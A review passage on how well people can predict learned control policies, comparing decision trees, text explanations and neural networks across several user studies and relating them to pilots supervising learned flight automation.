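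The choice of task helped the tree. In its readable form, the tree averaged a score of 499.5 at pole balancing, against 500 for the network. At landing a simulated spacecraft, the readable tree averaged −88 and the network 87.7. A tree gives one fixed action for each of its final branches, so it has to approximate a gradual response with steps. To stay within 100 feet per minute of a climb rate that falls from 1,500 to zero, it would need eight branches for altitude alone, and more if it also had to account for weight or airspeed.

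### Preferred explanations and better predictions

Ratings like those in the pole-balancing study are a risky substitute for measuring accuracy. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) measured both in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, and the two results conflicted.

Researchers recruited 231 people online to predict the actions of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each person watched a one-minute video of the car and then four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose the car's next actions from five options. They then did the same task with a written version of the car's policy. Depending on their group, this was a decision tree, ordinary text, text with simpler wording and indentation, or a computer program.

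People with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with ordinary text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Participants with little computing experience did predict better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant complained that the program only caused second-guessing. A format that helps an engineer review a controller may therefore be wrong for the crew.

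The study compared ways of explaining one kind of policy and did not include a neural network. The car followed a decision tree, so the explanations could describe its policy exactly, which nobody can do in a few lines for a large network.

Besides explanations, the study varied whether the car crashed or reached the finish line at the end of the introductory video, with the same policy driving in both cases. Seeing the car finish improved participants' attitude toward it but had no detectable effect on their predictions. This is one more reason not to treat trust as a measure of how well people anticipate a system.

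### Measuring simulatability without people

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that a computer could make instead. They started from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's distinction between the effort of working out one action and the effort of reading the whole policy. They measured the first by how long a computer took to work out an action, and the second by the size of the policy's program in bytes.

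One study trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate expert networks. The policies were decision trees, linear formulas or networks with only a few units. The study rewrote them as plain Python programs that run one operation at a time, because software shortcuts would otherwise have hidden the differences in complexity.

Trees were quicker than networks, as earlier studies with human readers would suggest. Measured by program size, though, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A tree uses only one of its branches to produce an action, but a reader has to read every branch to understand the whole tree. Similarly, a pilot using mode-based automation needs only the active mode's rules to predict the next command, but may need any of the switching rules to foresee a change of mode.

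The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how long a policy took to compute an action. None of the small policies could solve Seaquest, a video game with 180 inputs. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of performance and simplicity on the spacecraft landing task, and a decision tree did on the game Pong.

These measurements are a reasonable way to rank thousands of policies, but they probably understate how much easier a tree is to trace by hand. A processor multiplies two numbers almost as quickly as it compares them, but a person takes much longer to multiply them. The measurements also don't measure how well someone could predict the policy from watching it. The car in the valley would get the same score whether or not its behaviour had an obvious pattern.

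### Tracing a copy of the network

Designers might hope to let a network fly the aircraft while the crew learns a readable copy of it. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested this kind of copying on two video games and the spacecraft landing task, fitting decision trees and formulas to recordings of what trained networks did.

For one of the landing networks, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78 percent of situations, so someone who traced the tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network 22 percent of the time. The agreement rate is also a poor guide to how much the mistakes matter. A logistic formula, which converts weighted sums of the inputs into a probability for each action, agreed with the same network in only 73 percent of situations. But when each controlled the landing itself, the formula earned about twice the network's score and the tree earned less than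 half of it.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to trace one tree, a copy of a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man, in four situations. They recorded answers, response times and trust ratings, but present the answers in a chart for each question instead of giving an overall accuracy. The study had no network or other model for comparison. The tree's inputs were 16 numbered features with no stated meaning. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree tests feature 13 first, so it is hard to reconstruct what the participants did. At most, the study tests whether people can follow a tree. Pilots might find the task easier with inputs they understand, such as altitude and airspeed.

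### Predicting an agent from experience

A crew supervising a learned policy would have no tree to trace, so studies in which people watch an agent and then predict its actions are more relevant. The most informative is Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a simple strategy game in which a trained neural network controls a tank. At each of 14 decision points, the network had to attack one of four objects on the map. The 124 participants, who had no background in AI, predicted which one it would attack, then saw what it did and how the score changed.

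One group saw nothing else. After each prediction, the other groups also got explanations in the form of heat maps of the inputs that mattered most, bar charts of the rewards the network estimated for each choice, or both.

Accuracy varied widely between decision points. At four of them, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations predicted correctly. When the network did something counter-intuitive, every group scored 25 percent or less, which is no better than picking an object at random. No group showed any sign of improving over the 14 decisions.

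A score below chance means that people had a theory and it was wrong. Many expected the tank to attack the enemy with the least health. This was correct at the sixth decision but wrong at the fourth, where 77 percent of participants were mistaken. At the tenth, the network chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, because its choice also depended on the tank's own health. "It attacks the weakest" is the kind of informal category pilots might invent, and these participants kept using it where it failed.

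The tank's behavior also changed when it was close to destruction, and it tended to go on what Anderson and colleagues call suicide missions. The network had no mode for this and was responding to the tank's health, one of its inputs. Only 15 of the 124 people mentioned the change when they described the agent afterwards. A label on the screen might have helped more of them notice, though airline pilots also miss many mode changes shown on the annunciator.

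Explanations helped people describe the agent more than they helped them predict its actions. The group that saw both the heat maps and the bar charts gave significantly better descriptions at the end than the group that saw neither. But at three decision points, this group made the worst predictions and the group with no explanations made the best. Some people with both kinds of explanation tried to use everything they had seen, and others complained that the information was confusing. The bar charts seemed to help with the fourth decision, so the effect depended on the situation.

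Anderson and colleagues warn that 14 decisions may have been too few for people to learn the agent's habits. They also simplified the game so that everyone faced the same choices.

### Working out what the agent wants

People can predict an agent better if they work out the trade-offs behind its actions instead of memorising the actions. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), participants watched a simulated robot move around a small grid and then predicted its whole path on grids they had not seen. One robot delivered packages and was penalised for each step and for crossing mud. The display showed the mud as plain coloured shapes, so participants could not guess the penalty by recognising the terrain.

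Each demonstration narrows down the penalty. Suppose the robot goes two steps out of its way to avoid the mud. Crossing it must then cost at least as much as two steps. If the robot later crosses the mud to avoid a detour of six steps, the penalty is at most six. The observer still can't say what it will do about a detour of four. In general, if **w** lists how much the robot values each feature and **μ** counts how much of each feature a route includes, every demonstrated route tells the observer that

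**w** · **μ**(route taken) ≥ **w** · **μ**(any other route)

Participants who reasoned roughly like this made the best predictions. Narayan also found that people remembered a policy better over time if they had corrected wrong demonstrations and explained their reasoning aloud. An instructor could apply this by showing a crew a level-off that the policy would not fly and asking what is wrong with it.

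In earlier work in the same line, people's understanding of subtle policies seemed to reach a ceiling, even after several kinds of teaching. The robots in the thesis were also easier to study than a neural network. They followed the best possible route for a short list of rewards, so the true reward weights always explained their behaviour. A network approximates its training goal, and may stop doing so outside its training distribution, so a crew that has correctly worked out what the designers wanted could still be surprised by its behaviour.

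### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that experts can learn unlabelled behaviour from examples. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that lead to a sequence of moves and are missing from human games. They then found positions where each pattern matters.

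In one such position, most players would take a pawn with the rook and press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives the opponent time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage. The researchers found such patterns hard to name without oversimplifying, so they taught them through examples.

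The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the share of positions in which each player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
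|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24 to about 47 percent. This is evidence against the claim that people need names to learn what a network will do. But after direct teaching, the players still missed more than half of the positions in a game they had studied all their lives.

Before showing patterns to the grandmasters, Schut and colleagues discarded any that another AI program couldn't learn from examples. The result therefore doesn't show that people could learn a typical part of AlphaZero's behaviour. The study, which they call a proof of concept, also had only four players and no group that skipped the studying, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from practice or from easier positions.

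A strong chess move has reasons that a grandmaster can check by analysing the position, but a learned flight controller's actions might not. If the controller eases its climb at 9,720 feet when 9,750 would have been just as good, there may be no reason behind the choice of altitude for a pilot to discover.

### From the laboratory to the cockpit

None of the rule sets in these experiments is much like real autoflight logic, mainly because they have no memory. A decision tree like the one in the pole-balancing study chooses an action from the current situation alone, with no active mode to remember and nothing armed earlier. In the notation for flight controllers, it is *a* = π(*s*), just like a frozen learned policy without memory. The experiments therefore compare a function that people can read with one that they can't. They leave out the need to keep track of active and armed modes, which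 is what makes modes confusing, and this omission favours explicit rules.

The rule sets were also small. Participants had the few branches and all the relevant numbers in front of them, whereas pilots have to remember much longer rules and first work out which mode is active.

Anderson and colleagues also put participants under little time pressure, allowing eight minutes for most predictions, while a crew approaching a level-off may have less than half a minute. Extra time helps someone tracing a rule more than someone relying on a feel for the agent's behaviour. A slow test therefore probably makes written rules look better than they would in flight, where a hurried crew would be working from memory and habit with either controller.

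Testing people on discrete actions puts a continuous policy at a disadvantage. Smoothness makes prediction errors small, but most of these studies can't measure that benefit because they score each answer as simply right or wrong. Suppose a test divides climb rates into bands 250 feet per minute wide and asks the pilot to name the band. If the pilot's estimates are always 50 feet per minute too high and the true rates are evenly spread, one answer in five will fall in the wrong band. A test that accepted any estimate within 100 feet per minute would mark every answer correct.

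Study participants also had as little as a one-minute video or 14 decisions to learn from, whereas a crew sees hundreds of level-offs in service. Short studies therefore probably underestimate how well pilots would learn a frozen policy's ordinary behaviour. They may be a better guide to rare situations, where crews also have little experience.

Some differences between Silva and colleagues' study and real flight favour the network over explicit rules. Their simplified network was easier to trace than a real one, although a crew would be unlikely to trace a network in flight. Participants were also new to the rules, whereas airline pilots have trained on modes for years and would find mode-based automation easier to predict at the start of a comparison today.

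The effect of using people who aren't pilots is harder to judge. Pilots know how aircraft respond and what a sensible level-off looks like, while the students had no similar knowledge of the tank they were predicting in an invented game. This knowledge should help most with a learned policy that flies as a pilot would, since the crew has no rule to use instead. If the policy flies in an efficient but unfamiliar way, the same knowledge could make pilots confidently wrong, as intuition did for the people who scored below chance.
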